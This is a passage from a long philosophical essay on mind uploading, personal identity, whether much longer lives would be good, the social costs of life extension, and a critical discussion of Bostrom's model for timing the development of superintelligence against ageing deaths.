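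An experiment would not settle this. In *The Future of the Mind*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2019) suggests putting chips into the brain areas that underlie consciousness and watching for deficits. If patients lose nothing, she argues, that kind of chip can probably support consciousness. But a patient with perfect chips would report that nothing had changed, whether or not that was true. Chalmers says there would be no point in trying his own experiment for the same reason. Schneider's test could detect a chip that failed to copy the function of the tissue it replaced, but not a loss of experience that left function intact, which is the only kind in dispute.

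### Rooms, circuits and living bodies

Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, he follows the rules for matching symbols, and he hands back fluent answers. He understands none of the Chinese, and Searle thought that a computer running a program is in the same position.

Functionalists usually reply that the man in the room is only a component, and that the question is whether the whole system understands. Chalmers connects the room to the brain by imagining a series of small steps. Each neuron is replaced by a tiny person who does its job, and these people then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records, until one person does everything. If the records still affect one another as the neurons did, the argument from gradual replacement applies again. The person doing the work would not have the experiences,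 any more than a single neuron does.

Another common objection is that a simulated storm makes nothing wet, so a simulated brain should feel nothing. Chalmers answers that a simulated computer really is a computer, because simulation preserves properties that depend on organisation, though not those that depend on material. The objection therefore works only if consciousness, like wetness, depends on material. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to define the kind of organisation a simulation would have to preserve. A film of brain activity does not qualify, because changing one frame would not change the next. A giant table of stored answers can also fail to qualify, even if its answers are perfect, because it may lack the brain's internal mechanisms. A simulation qualifies if its physical states affect one another as the brain's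 do, including when something disturbs them. Kanai and Ma prove that it would then share any property that depends only on such organisation, though they acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions. They do not show that consciousness is such a property.

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a different answer because it is about physical hardware. The theory begins with features of experience, such as its unity. Someone who sees the word HONEYMOON has a single experience rather than separate experiences of HONEY and MOON. Tononi infers that the physical basis of an experience must also be a unit, whose parts affect one another so thoroughly that dividing it anywhere would destroy some of its causal structure. A quantity called phi measures the degree of this unity. An ordinary computer scores very low whatever program it runs,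 because its circuits break down into many small modules. *Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2014) concludes that even a faithful simulation of a human brain on a digital computer would experience next to nothing. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a computer that simulates another system perfectly, and finds that the two match in function but not in the structure that the theory equates with experience.

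The theory does not rule out consciousness in silicon. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain whose causal structure closely resembled a natural one would be conscious in the way that people are. On this view, hardware would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to upload. Chips that physically replaced her neurons, with the same connections, could keep her conscious, but an emulation in a data centre would feel almost nothing, even though it talked just as she did. Chalmers describes a form of gradual uploading in which tiny robots pass each neuron's work by radio to a computer. On Tononi's theory, her experience would fade away during that procedure without any change in her behaviour.

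*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual replacement to criticise Tononi's theory for this reason. Kanai and Ma object to treating hardware components as the units. Using other units, such as patterns spread over many components, might reveal an integrated structure that the usual analysis misses. The theory allows consciousness at only one level of description in any system, so the dispute over uploads partly depends on whether that rule is correct. The theory also has consequences that many researchers find hard to believe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that, under the theory, a large enough grid of simple logic gates doing nothing intelligent could be more conscious than a person, and Tononi accepted this. The theory is a reason to be careful about the hardware, but a weak basis for declaring every emulation unconscious.

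Seth thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He argues that the brain's first job is to keep the body alive by predicting and regulating things like heart rate, and that emotions are how this regulation feels from the inside. The drive to stay alive extends to each cell, which constantly rebuilds itself, and Seth sees no level at which one could separate computation from life. He adds that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. That is weak evidence, since until the twentieth century everything that could play chess was alive too. Seth says that he has no conclusive argument and that his is a minority view. Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth cites may not be unique to living things.

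Seth's point about time is harder for functionalists to answer. An algorithm depends only on the order of its steps, so a computer could take a microsecond or a million years over each one. An emulation could take a century to run one second of toothache. A functionalist must either accept that this would hurt as much as a second of ordinary toothache or count timing as part of the organisation that matters. Counting timing would be a real concession, but a fast enough computer could meet that requirement without being alive.

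### Four views of personal identity

An emulation's opinion would not settle whether the original person had survived. One respondent to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead, pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, still be enthusiastic.

Philosophers have four main views of what makes a later person the same as an earlier one. On the psychological view, it is overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. On the biological view, it is the survival of a living brain or body. On the closest-continuer view, which Robert Nozick proposed in 1981, a person survives as the later being that continues her most closely, if it is close enough and no other is equally close. On the further-fact view, identity depends on something beyond all physical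 and psychological connections, such as a soul.

The table assumes that the emulation is conscious.

| View | Scan that destroys the brain | Scan that leaves her alive | Gradual replacement | Backup restored after death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | She survives | Both continue her, which creates a puzzle | She survives | She survives without her latest memories |
| Biological | She dies | She is the original | She dies when too little living brain remains | She stays dead |
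| Closest-continuer | She survives as the emulation | She is the original | She survives | She survives if the backup is recent enough |
| Further-fact | Unknown | At most one of them is her | Unknown | Unknown |

Philosophers disagree about all of this. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 34 per cent favoured a psychological view of personal identity, 17 per cent a biological view and 12 per cent a further-fact view. Respondents were also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. About 38 per cent said the traveller would survive and 31 per cent said the traveller would die. When David Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers about uploading in 2020, just over half said the person would die and just over a quarter said the person would survive.

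### The duplication argument

Scans that leave the original alive pose a problem for the psychological view. Suppose a scanner copies Dave's brain without harming him, and a computer starts running the emulation.

1. The man in the chair and the emulation both have Dave's memories, intentions and character.
2. If psychological continuity were enough to make someone Dave, both of them would be Dave.
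3. Two things that are each identical to a third are identical to each other, so the man and the emulation would be one person.
4. But they are two people, since one can sleep while the other is awake, and one can die while the other lives.
5. So psychological continuity is not enough.

Chalmers extends this into an argument for pessimism about destructive uploading. If the emulation is not Dave while the original lives, it is hard to see how destroying the original could make it Dave, since the emulation is exactly the same in both cases.

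Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an extract from Schneider's book *Artificial You* (2019), uses a Robert Sawyer novel to illustrate the problem. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to move his mind into an android. After the scan, he is still in his own body with the tumour, while the android has his memories and legal identity. Schneider concludes that a person must be more than her pattern, and that survival may also require a continuous path through space and time. Under that condition, the android is someone else, because Jake's path leads from the scanner to exile on the Moon. She says the condition would rule out surviving by any kind of uploading. It is less clear that it rules out gradual replacement inside the skull, where the brain never leaves its path.

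The closest-continuer view avoids the contradiction by counting the original as Dave while he is alive. But a person's survival can then depend on events that have no physical effect on him. If the emulation is running in London and the original is on life support in Sydney, whether the emulation is Dave depends on whether the life-support machine keeps working. Ties are a worse problem, because a company that restored two equally good backups by mistake would have failed to bring its customer back, although restoring either one alone would have succeeded.

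### Parfit and branching

Derek Parfit drew a more radical conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined surgeons dividing a person's brain and putting each half into a new body, where it carries on her memories and character. If only one half had survived, most people would say that she had survived with it. But both halves survive, and she cannot be identical to two different people, so strictly speaking she no longer exists. Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure, and concluded that people should care about psychological connection and continuity rather than identity. Unlike identity, these can hold between one person now and two people later.

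On this view, Dave has what matters in both the man and the emulation. Some writers on uploading, including Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley, say instead that a person can branch, so both successors continue Dave but neither is the other. They must therefore deny that being the same person over time is strict logical identity, because that would make the two successors one. Their practical advice is close to Parfit's.

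Branching explains Jake's disappointment in the scanner. Before the scan he had two futures. Someone with his memories was bound to wake up on the table feeling cheated, while someone else with those memories woke up in the android and thought the procedure had worked. Jake's mistake was to expect only the better future.

But branching offers little comfort after the split. Parfit considered a man who learns, after his duplicate has started its own life, that he himself will die within days. Parfit thought this about as good as ordinary survival. Few people in that position would agree, and Parfit's own account supports them. The duplicate continues the man as he was when he entered the scanner, but not the man who is now afraid, because everything he has thought and felt since the scan ends with him. Branching also leaves practical disputes open, such as which of the two owns the house.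 Chalmers finds it natural to say that the biological Dave keeps Dave's possessions and friends.

The same difficulty affects backups. Suppose a woman makes a backup on Monday and dies in a car crash on Friday. Nothing she did after Monday affected the backup. If someone had switched it on that Monday, it would have been a second person by Friday, and the crash would still have ended her life. Keeping the backup switched off until the crash does not obviously change that.

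A defender can reply that she has merely lost four days of memory, as people sometimes do after a concussion. One difference is that the person who wakes from a concussion, unlike the restored emulation, developed from the person who lived through the lost days. Someone who thinks like Parfit may not mind losing four days. But if the last backup was twenty years old, the emulation might never have met the woman's children, and it would be much harder to justify calling her "restored".

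### Does it help to go slowly?

Chalmers thinks the best case for surviving an upload is gradual replacement. Suppose doctors replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work in the same way, and he stays conscious throughout. No single operation seems to kill him. If he is the same person after each operation as before it, he is the same person after a hundred months, when no neurons remain. Doctors could also do the work in days, hours or seconds. Chalmers argues for optimism about destructive uploading on the grounds that no particular speed looks fatal, so perhaps replacing everything at once would not be fatal either.

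The argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never stops a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. A critic can say that Dave survives each operation almost completely but doesn't survive the whole series. Chalmers replies that brains replace their own matter over the years, so a critic who thinks gradual replacement kills Dave has to explain why this natural replacement doesn't kill us.

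He has not settled on either argument. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate before trying it, and he is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is survival. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene have argued against this middle position. At 1,000 neurons a second, replacement would take about 1,000 days. The rate could be raised in tiny steps until all the neurons were replaced at once, and they see no speed at which a person could suddenly start to die. They say that replacing all the neurons at once differs from scanning the brain and building a copy elsewhere only in how far the new parts are from the old ones.

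Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that the speed of replacement matters because it affects causation. A lasting object causes its own later states, as a tree is here today largely because it was here yesterday. In gradual replacement, each new part joins a brain that is still mostly in place, and the two continue to affect each other. If every part is replaced at once, nothing of the old object remains to carry on. Weber compares this to a Michelangelo statue, which could survive having bits replaced over centuries, but if it crumbled and someone rebuilt it, even from the original marble, the result would be a replica.

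Weber's account fits what most people say about trees and statues. Its fit with minds is less certain, because whether a statue counts as the same one may be partly a matter of convention. Gradual replacement also involves more copying than the comparison suggests. Each chip would have to copy its neuron's behaviour before taking over, so the procedure consists of billions of small scans. It differs from scanning the whole brain at once in that the rest of the brain keeps working during each replacement.

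Nobody is close to being able to upload a human brain. Researchers are pursuing a different kind of uploading from the one philosophers trust most, since slicing and scanning a preserved brain is destructive uploading with a long delay. If a preserved brain could instead be revived, Chalmers would compare the patient to someone waking from a long coma.

### Schneider on merging with AI

Brain chips could also end a person's existence while her body survives. Schneider warns that people who merge with AI might end their own lives without knowing it, and Futurism quotes her describing such a merger in the *Financial Times* as "suicide for the human mind". This could happen in two ways. If a chip took over the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness but could not support experience, the patient would become an unconscious imitation of herself. Or the chips might work perfectly but change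 her so much that the resulting person was someone else.

Her second warning is awkward for Kurzweil, who compares a person to the pattern that water makes as it flows past rocks in a stream, which lasts even though the water constantly changes. If a person is a pattern, a merger that makes their mind a million times more powerful will alter that pattern. Chalmers thinks a person would survive even a complete overhaul if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage.

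Schneider and Chalmers require different amounts of sameness. If a woman keeps 98 per cent of her memories and traits from each year to the next, about 36 per cent of the originals remain after fifty years. If a merger replaced half of her memories and traits every year, less than 0.1 per cent of the originals would remain after ten years, although each year's self would still share half with the next. Parfit thought that direct connections between the earlier and later selves matter as well as the chain of links from each year to the next, and that direct connections come in degrees. On that view, a fast merger would be a partial death, while a slower one would be more like growing up.

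### Replicas of the dead

Most of the dead left only records, not a preserved brain. Kurzweil's father Fredric, a conductor and pianist, died in 1970, and Kurzweil kept his letters, lectures and notes. The family turned them into a chatbot, which Kurzweil's daughter Amy describes in her graphic memoir *Artificial* (2023). It answered questions by selecting sentences Fredric had written. Kurzweil has argued that a more advanced replica could be more like his father than his father would have been had he lived. That may be true, since fifty more years would have changed him, but as Chalmers's twin example shows, perfectly resembling a man does not make someone that man.

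Newer replicas of the dead say things those people never said. The app 2wai, which appeared in November 2025, makes talking avatars from a few minutes of video. Its advertisement shows a pregnant woman consulting an avatar of her dead mother, and the avatar later talking to her son as he grows up. In May 2025 a court in Arizona watched an AI likeness of Christopher Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead in 2021, deliver a speech written by his sister forgiving the killer. Meta, which owns Facebook, obtained a patent in December 2025 on a language model that could keep posting in a dead user's style, but said in 2026 that it had no plans to build one.

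Chalmers takes seriously a far more ambitious way of reconstructing a person from records, in which a superintelligence combines brain scans, genetic data, video, writings and other people's memories to produce a system that works almost exactly as the person's brain did. Someone who accepts destructive scanning as survival might accept this too, but Weber would presumably class it with the rebuilt statue.

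Today's records of a person contain far too little information to replicate them fully. Ten million words of someone's writing and speech would fill about 60 megabytes. A human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, and storing a single bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 200,000 times as much. Much of the difference may not matter, because all human brains have a great deal in common, but anyone building a replica would still have to invent whatever the records leave out.

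A chatbot that convincingly imitates a dead woman is weaker evidence that she survived than an equally convincing emulation of her brain. Engineers train the chatbot to reproduce her phrasing, so its success is evidence only that the training worked. An emulation would be copied from her brain without any training on her letters. If it told her jokes, the best explanation would be that the engineers had copied whatever in her brain produced them.

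The same difference affects how well each one's reports would serve as evidence of consciousness. A chatbot that says it is lonely has learned the word from millions of lonely people. If an emulation said it was lonely, the report would come from a copy of the process that made the woman say so when she was alive, and a functionalist would have good reason to believe it. The argument from gradual replacement does not support the chatbot's claim, because the chatbot's organisation never matched that of her brain.

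## Would a much longer life be good?

Living for centuries, in a repaired body or as an emulation, is worth wanting only if the extra years are good for the person who lives them. Someone who thinks death harms nobody will see little point in postponing it, so the argument has to start with whether death is a harm.

### Is death bad for the person who dies?

In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, written in about 300 BC, Epicurus argued against wanting a much longer life. Good and bad require awareness, he said, and death ends awareness. While a person exists, death has not arrived, and once it arrives the person is gone, so it can harm neither the living nor the dead. He thought that accepting this would cure people of the longing for immortality. He also said that a wise person wants the most pleasant life, not merely the longest, just as people choose food for its taste and not only for the size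 of the portion.

The usual reply is that death is bad because of what it takes away. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argued that something can be bad for a man even if he never feels it, as when his friends betray him and he never finds out. An Epicurean can answer that the betrayed man might have found out, whereas the dead cannot. The philosopher John Martin Fischer therefore added to the example a guard who would stop the news from ever reaching the man, as Cyr recounts in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?* The betrayal seems no less bad for the man even when he could not have found out.

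Nagel's closest comparison with death is a brain injury that leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant. The man does not mind his condition, but most people would call it a catastrophe for him and pity the adult he used to be. Martha Nussbaum objected that in this case somebody still exists who has suffered the loss. Cyr thinks neither side can find an example that would move the other. But the Epicurean view is hard to accept because it implies that a painless death at 30 is no worse for the person than one at 90.

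Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, added that nobody minds not having existed before birth. Nagel answered that a later death would have given the same person more life, whereas a much earlier birth would have produced somebody else. This answer did not fully satisfy him. Robert Nozick had suggested imagining that people grow from spores, which could have hatched thousands of years sooner. Such people would have missed many years of life by being born late, but they would be unlikely to feel about those years the way people feel about death.

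If death is bad because it deprives people of good years, how bad it is depends on how many good years they could have had. Nagel wrote that if people normally lived for a thousand years, death at 80 would be a tragedy, and that at present "it may just be a more widespread tragedy". By the same reasoning, death would not be bad for someone who had no good years left, and Bernard Williams thought that everyone would eventually reach that point.

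### The Makropulos argument

Williams's 1973 essay takes its name from a play by Karel Čapek. In the play, Elina Makropulos drinks an elixir at 42 and stays at that biological age for 300 years. By then everything bores her, and she chooses to die.

Williams separated two kinds of desire. A woman who expects to be alive next week may want a dentist to treat her tooth, but she does not stay alive for the sake of the dentist. Wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up can be a reason to stay alive, and Williams called desires of this kind categorical. His argument is a dilemma:

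1. A person has reason to want a longer life only if it serves her categorical desires.
2. If her character stays the same, only a limited range of experiences suits it. In a long enough life she will have had them all, and tedium follows.
3. If her character changes enough to make life fresh again, the later life no longer serves the aims for which she wanted to survive.
4. So a long enough life gives her no reason to want it, whether she changes or not.

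Fischer attacked the second premise in *Why Immortality is Not so Bad* (1994). He distinguished pleasures that exhaust themselves, such as climbing a mountain once to prove that one can, from repeatable ones, such as good meals and music, which people want again as long as they do not come too often. According to Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer sees no reason why well-spaced pleasures should ever run out.

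Some desires may not run out. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) distinguishes desires for one's own experiences from desires about other people. A woman who wants her descendants to flourish has the second kind of desire, and each birth in the family gives her another person to want this for.

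Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, points out that repetition bores people only if they remember it. Ordinary human memory is fairly good for recent years but fades further back, so it would keep a long life fresh, especially if near-identical experiences were a few hundred years apart. Greene adds that doctors already treat depression with drugs and nobody thinks the patient has become someone else, so future doctors might treat boredom too. The point about drugs is less convincing, because boredom is sometimes justified. If a woman really had exhausted everything worth doing, a pill that stopped her minding would not give her anything worth doing. Forgetting also has a drawback, because it weakens her connection to the life she wanted to prolong.

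How serious these problems are depends on the length of the life. Many people could easily fill 150 years. Someone who starts at 20 and spends thirty years on each career would have time for four by then. The threat from change is also mild. Suppose again that a woman keeps 98 per cent of her memories and traits from each year to the next. She would still have about 30 per cent of those she had at 20 when she reached 80, and 7 per cent at 150. Most 20-year-olds want to reach 80, even though at that rate they will have lost most of their present memories and traits by then.

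A life of 1,000 years has room for 32 such careers, which may sound exciting or exhausting, probably depending on temperament. By the end, almost nothing would remain of the 20-year-old, who may have little more reason to care about her distant successor than about a stranger. But she doesn't have to decide at 20 to live to 1,000. At 900 she needs only a reason to want to be 901, when she will still have 98 per cent of what she has at 900. She could live the whole thousand years for a series of such reasons, even though no single one lasted throughout.

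Endless life is a harder case because a brain with a finite number of possible states must eventually repeat some of them, however well its owner spaces out her pleasures. As Vinge saw, she could avoid this only by growing without limit, but then the problem of change returns. If her memory faded, she would never notice the repetition, but it is unclear whether the ten-thousandth forgotten repetition would add any value to her life. Greene reports that Nagel, who could not imagine getting tired of life, wondered whether Williams was simply more easily bored. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) concludes that neither side in the debate has firm grounds for its claims.

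Faragher (2015), in *Should we treat aging as a disease?*, objects that critics of immortality are attacking something nobody can have. Biology could at most offer a life without ageing, which accidents and disease would still end. This is a fair answer to objections that apply only to endless life, but not to Williams's argument. If his argument works, it also applies to any finite life long enough for a person to run out of experiences that matter to someone of their character, as Elina had by the age of 342.

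### If people could choose to stop

Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion. A few people with unusual psychologies might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. How much a person risks by making that bet depends on whether she can later choose to die. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Would Immortality be Desirable?* (2012) explains that Elina could choose after 300 years between another dose and a natural death. If a woman enjoyed 500 years and then chose to die after ten dull ones, she would have lost very little by extending her life.

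One objection to a much longer life is that people who tire of it might be unable to choose to end it. First Things' *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (2009) expresses doubt that people could make that choice, because death is harder to accept when it is no longer inevitable. The bioethicist Leon Kass makes a related point by citing Montaigne, who found that he clung to life much less when he was ill. Healthy people might therefore live for centuries despite being bored, because they would be too afraid to die.

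This objection is weaker against rejuvenation therapies than it looks, because patients would have to keep taking them. Someone who declined the next treatment would start to age again and go through the same gradual decline that is supposed to make death acceptable, without ever having to choose a date to die. An emulation would be in a worse position, because it would not age if it did nothing, and whoever controls the computer could keep it running against its will.

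A wish to die can also pass. Greene notes that a person may lose her categorical desires only for a time, as happens in depression, and someone with centuries ahead of her would lose more than anyone now alive if she mistook a bad decade for a permanent condition and chose to die. She also has more time to wait and get help.

### Does value depend on limited time?

Kass thinks mortality is a blessing even for people who stay healthy. In his 2001 First Things essay *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, he listed four benefits of a limited life. The first is that it keeps people interested; he doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 per cent more games. It also makes people serious, because a deadline spurs them to do something worthwhile, whereas Homer's immortal gods are shallow and frivolous. It deepens people's love of beautiful things, which they know will fade. Finally, it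 makes nobility possible, because only someone who can die can give her life for others.

The tennis example proves too much, because if 25 per cent more games would add nothing, it is hard to see why players should mind losing the last few years of their current careers. On beauty, *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (Ringel, Ringel and Caplan, 2025) replies that most people would be delighted if a tulip bloomed for an extra month. People could still act nobly in any life that can end. A non-ageing woman who ran into a burning house to save a child would be risking perhaps 2,000 years instead of 40, which makes her braver by Kass's own standard.

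The argument from seriousness is better, since many people do work harder with a deadline. But Kass himself admits that the desire to understand doesn't need a deadline, and that the best friendships seem able to grow indefinitely. He calls these rare exceptions, but understanding and friendship are among the reasons people most often give for living.

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, argues that human values developed under a severe shortage of time. In an interview with Marshall, in *Death, Afterlife, Justice and Value*, he said that having so little time forces people to consider what is worth doing with it. He thinks people are confused when they wish that their present lives could go on for ever, because we have little idea what would matter to immortal beings, if anything did. He does not think people should welcome death, however, and the abstract of his *Fear,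 Death, and Confidence* affirms that it is reasonable to fear it.

Pain is a strong counterexample, because an immortal with a toothache would have a reason to want it to stop, even with endless time ahead of her. Scheffler has questioned whether immortals would still feel pleasure and pain, but Greene answers that this doubt makes sense only if their brains worked very differently from ours.

Time can be scarce even without death. Greene imagines a professor of great but unknown age who has 50 years left on her contract, and who will one day forget the people she now loves. A child is six for only one year, however long its parents live, and a mother who spends that year at the office can't get it back. Some choices would matter less, because a woman of 30 who expects to reach 150 can study medicine now and music later, but few people would call that a loss.

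Scheffler's conclusion is about immortality, and a person with 1,000 years could still run out of time. He also thinks that people's confidence in their values depends far more on expecting others to live on after them than on expecting to go on living themselves. He expects that many activities would seem pointless if no more children were ever born, even to people who would live out their normal span. Long-lived people could still expect others to live on after them, as long as humanity continued.

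### Emanuel's case for stopping at 75

The oncologist and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel published "Why I Hope to Die at 75" in *The Atlantic* in 2014, when he was 57. After 75, he would let any fatal illness take its course, even one that antibiotics could easily cure. He does not intend to end his life at that age, as Ehni (2024) explains in *Ethik des langen Lebens*, a German article on the ethics of long life. Emanuel argues that old people consume more and produce less, that recent gains in life expectancy have added years of illness, and that creative work declines until it stops.

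Ehni finds that Emanuel's own sources support a more hopeful view than his. Eileen Crimmins, whom Emanuel cites on illness, found that the period of poor health was getting shorter among Americans with higher incomes until 2001. The later losses were among people under 65, especially poorer ones, and better prevention could have avoided them. Dean Keith Simonton, whom Emanuel cites on creativity, found that output in many fields settles at about half its peak. When the peak comes also depends on when someone starts in a field, not simply on age. A person who took up a new subject at 90 might therefore have a second peak, though nobody can test this until there are 90-year-olds with young brains.

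Ringel and colleagues reply that research on ageing aims to add healthy years, in which a skilled surgeon might operate for three more decades. They are not neutral, because two of the three have ties to the Hevolution Foundation, which funds such research, and one of them also has ties to Life Biosciences, the company testing reprogramming in the eye.

Most of this dispute is about frailty. In Greek myth, the goddess Eos obtained immortality for her lover Tithonus, but not youth, so he withered for ever. If illness filled the last 15 years of an 80-year life, and medicine stretched every stage in proportion, a life of 150 years would include about 28 years of illness. Emanuel's argument is strong against that kind of life extension, but rejuvenation is meant to avoid the extra years of illness. According to Ehni, Emanuel also believes that the present lifespan is enough for people to fulfil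 their potential, even if they stay healthy. That may be a good reason for him to refuse treatment, but other people may judge their own potential differently.

### The costs to other people

Kass warns of a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by living longer but many people end up worse off when everyone does. Some social objections concern long lives themselves, and others concern how societies would distribute them. One way to tell the two kinds of objection apart is to suppose that everybody receives the treatment free on the same day.

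**Unequal access** would be a serious problem in practice, although it disappears under that supposition. Kass fears a world divided into mortals and immortals, and de Grey warned that there could be large-scale violence if treatments were as hard to get as AIDS drugs were at the time. Ehni notes that in some countries the gap in healthy life expectancy between social groups already exceeds the seven years that researchers hope to add in the coming decades.

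Ringel and colleagues want governments to widen access, and they expect prevention to be cheaper than treating late disease. Their examples of prevention, good sleep and friendship, are free but do not reverse aging. The price of a therapy that did would depend on the type of therapy. Faragher cites an estimate that a generic version of dasatinib, which kills some senescent cells, could cost as little as $4 a day, whereas some gene therapies cost more than $1 million per patient. Even a temporary delay in access would matter, because a person who waited 20 years for the first treatment would by then have nearly six times their original risk of dying, and might be too frail to benefit.

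**Pensions** would come under strain if people lived much longer and still retired at the present age. Someone who works from 20 to 65 and dies at 83 works two and a half years for each year of retirement. If she lived to 150 and still retired at 65, she would be retired for nearly two years for each year she worked. To keep the old ratio, she would have to retire at about 113. De Grey expects retirement benefits to disappear, because nobody would be frail. Ringel and colleagues expect economic gains in the trillions of dollars. But one of the studies they cite, by Dana Goldman and colleagues in 2013, also found that delayed ageing would greatly increase US spending on pensions and other benefits unless the age of eligibility rose.

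Population growth would remain a problem even with equal access, and wider access would make it worse. How much the population grows depends mainly on births. Imagine a country with three living generations of a million people each, where a new generation arrives every 30 years and nobody dies.

| Children per woman | Population after 300 years | Share in the youngest generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.8 million | 1% |
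| 2 | 13 million | 8% |
| 2.5 | 45 million | 21% |

With 1.5 children per woman, each generation is three-quarters the size of the last, and the population never exceeds six million. Real populations would also grow slowly. In 2010 Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova projected that if Swedes stopped ageing at 60 and kept having children at the 2005 rate, the population would grow by only about 22 per cent in a century. But these figures assume that women would not have more children, and women who did not age might be able to have them for much longer.

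Ringel and colleagues suggest that longer lives would reduce population pressure, because birth rates have fallen wherever death rates fell. This inference is weak because parents have fewer children when they expect more of them to survive, and giving grandparents an extra century would not improve children's chances of survival.

**New ideas** would replace old ones most slowly in the countries that avoided overpopulation. In the table, the youngest generation starts as a third of the country and shrinks to 1 per cent when women have 1.5 children each. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths win because their opponents die. Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues found some evidence for this. They studied the fields of 452 leading life scientists who died early, and reported in 2019 that outsiders then published more in those fields, including an unusual number of highly cited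 papers.

Ringel and colleagues answer that science and society change at least as fast now as when lives were shorter. That is true, but the world also has far more scientists now, which could hide any slowing effect of longer lives. A better answer is that a field needs its leaders to step aside, which they can do without dying, and nobody proposes withholding antibiotics from 70-year-old professors to speed up change in their fields.

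**Entrenched power** would also remain a problem even if everyone had equal access to treatment. If nine judges with lifetime appointments each had a one-in-2,000 chance of dying in any year, death would create a vacancy about once every 220 years. Fortunes would last too, since money that grows at 3 per cent a year multiplies nineteenfold in a century, and inheritance taxes apply only after death. Ringel and colleagues recommend term limits, and note that top executives of the largest American companies already leave after less than five years on average. Term limits and wealth taxes could solve much of the problem in countries where the powerful obey the law, but they would not remove a dictator. Stalin, Mao and Franco all held power until they died, and a treatment for ageing could have kept any of them in office for much longer.

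## Does ending death justify the risk of superintelligence?

If a much longer life would be good for most people, delays in treating ageing are harmful, because many people now alive will die before treatments exist. A superintelligence might bring the treatments sooner, but it might also kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the fullest case for hurrying despite this danger.

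Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison its opponents often make. Refusing to play Russian roulette is safe, but a patient with advanced heart disease who refuses a bypass operation will probably die of the disease. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, or 62 million a year, and a ban on superintelligence would not save them.

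The calculation counts only people who are alive now. This is a form of the person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses. The impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on the choice, so it treats extinction as the loss of every future generation as well as the deaths of eight billion people. Bostrom mostly took the impersonal view in his earlier work, but he sets it aside for now in the new paper.

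### A limit of 97 per cent

The simplest model compares never building superintelligence with building it today. Without it, people now alive have about 40 more years on average. If it goes well, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a remaining life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

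(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40.

So p must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

The first limit is so high because a small chance of an enormous gain can raise an average. At a risk of 96 per cent, people could expect 56 years instead of 40, but in 96 cases out of 100 they would all die immediately. Bostrom told critics in the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the model was never meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy would be higher with superintelligence at any risk below that.

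According to a footnote in the paper, p can stand for the share of the population that dies. One commenter pointed out that the model would then also favour killing 97 per cent of people for certain to give the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to a 97 per cent chance of extinction, because the 240 million survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that killing people deliberately may be worse than allowing technology to advance, and that the outcome would be very unequal. Both answers are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations the model leaves out.

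### How long to wait

Developers could also build superintelligence later, when safety research has made it less dangerous. But some people would die during the delay. Someone with a remaining life expectancy of 40 years has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in the next year.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent today and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. Launching now gives a person a 50 per cent chance of reaching the long life. If the launch is delayed a year, the risk falls to 45 per cent. Her chance of surviving that year is 0.975, so her overall chance is 0.975 × 0.55, or about 54 per cent, and waiting is better. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, a year's wait leaves her chance at almost 80 per cent, because the improvement in safety roughly offsets the danger of dying first.

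Bostrom shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly hazard before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the hazard afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk shrinks. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, r is 0.105 and the risk at launch should be 18.6 per cent. The table gives the best delay for several starting points.

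| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

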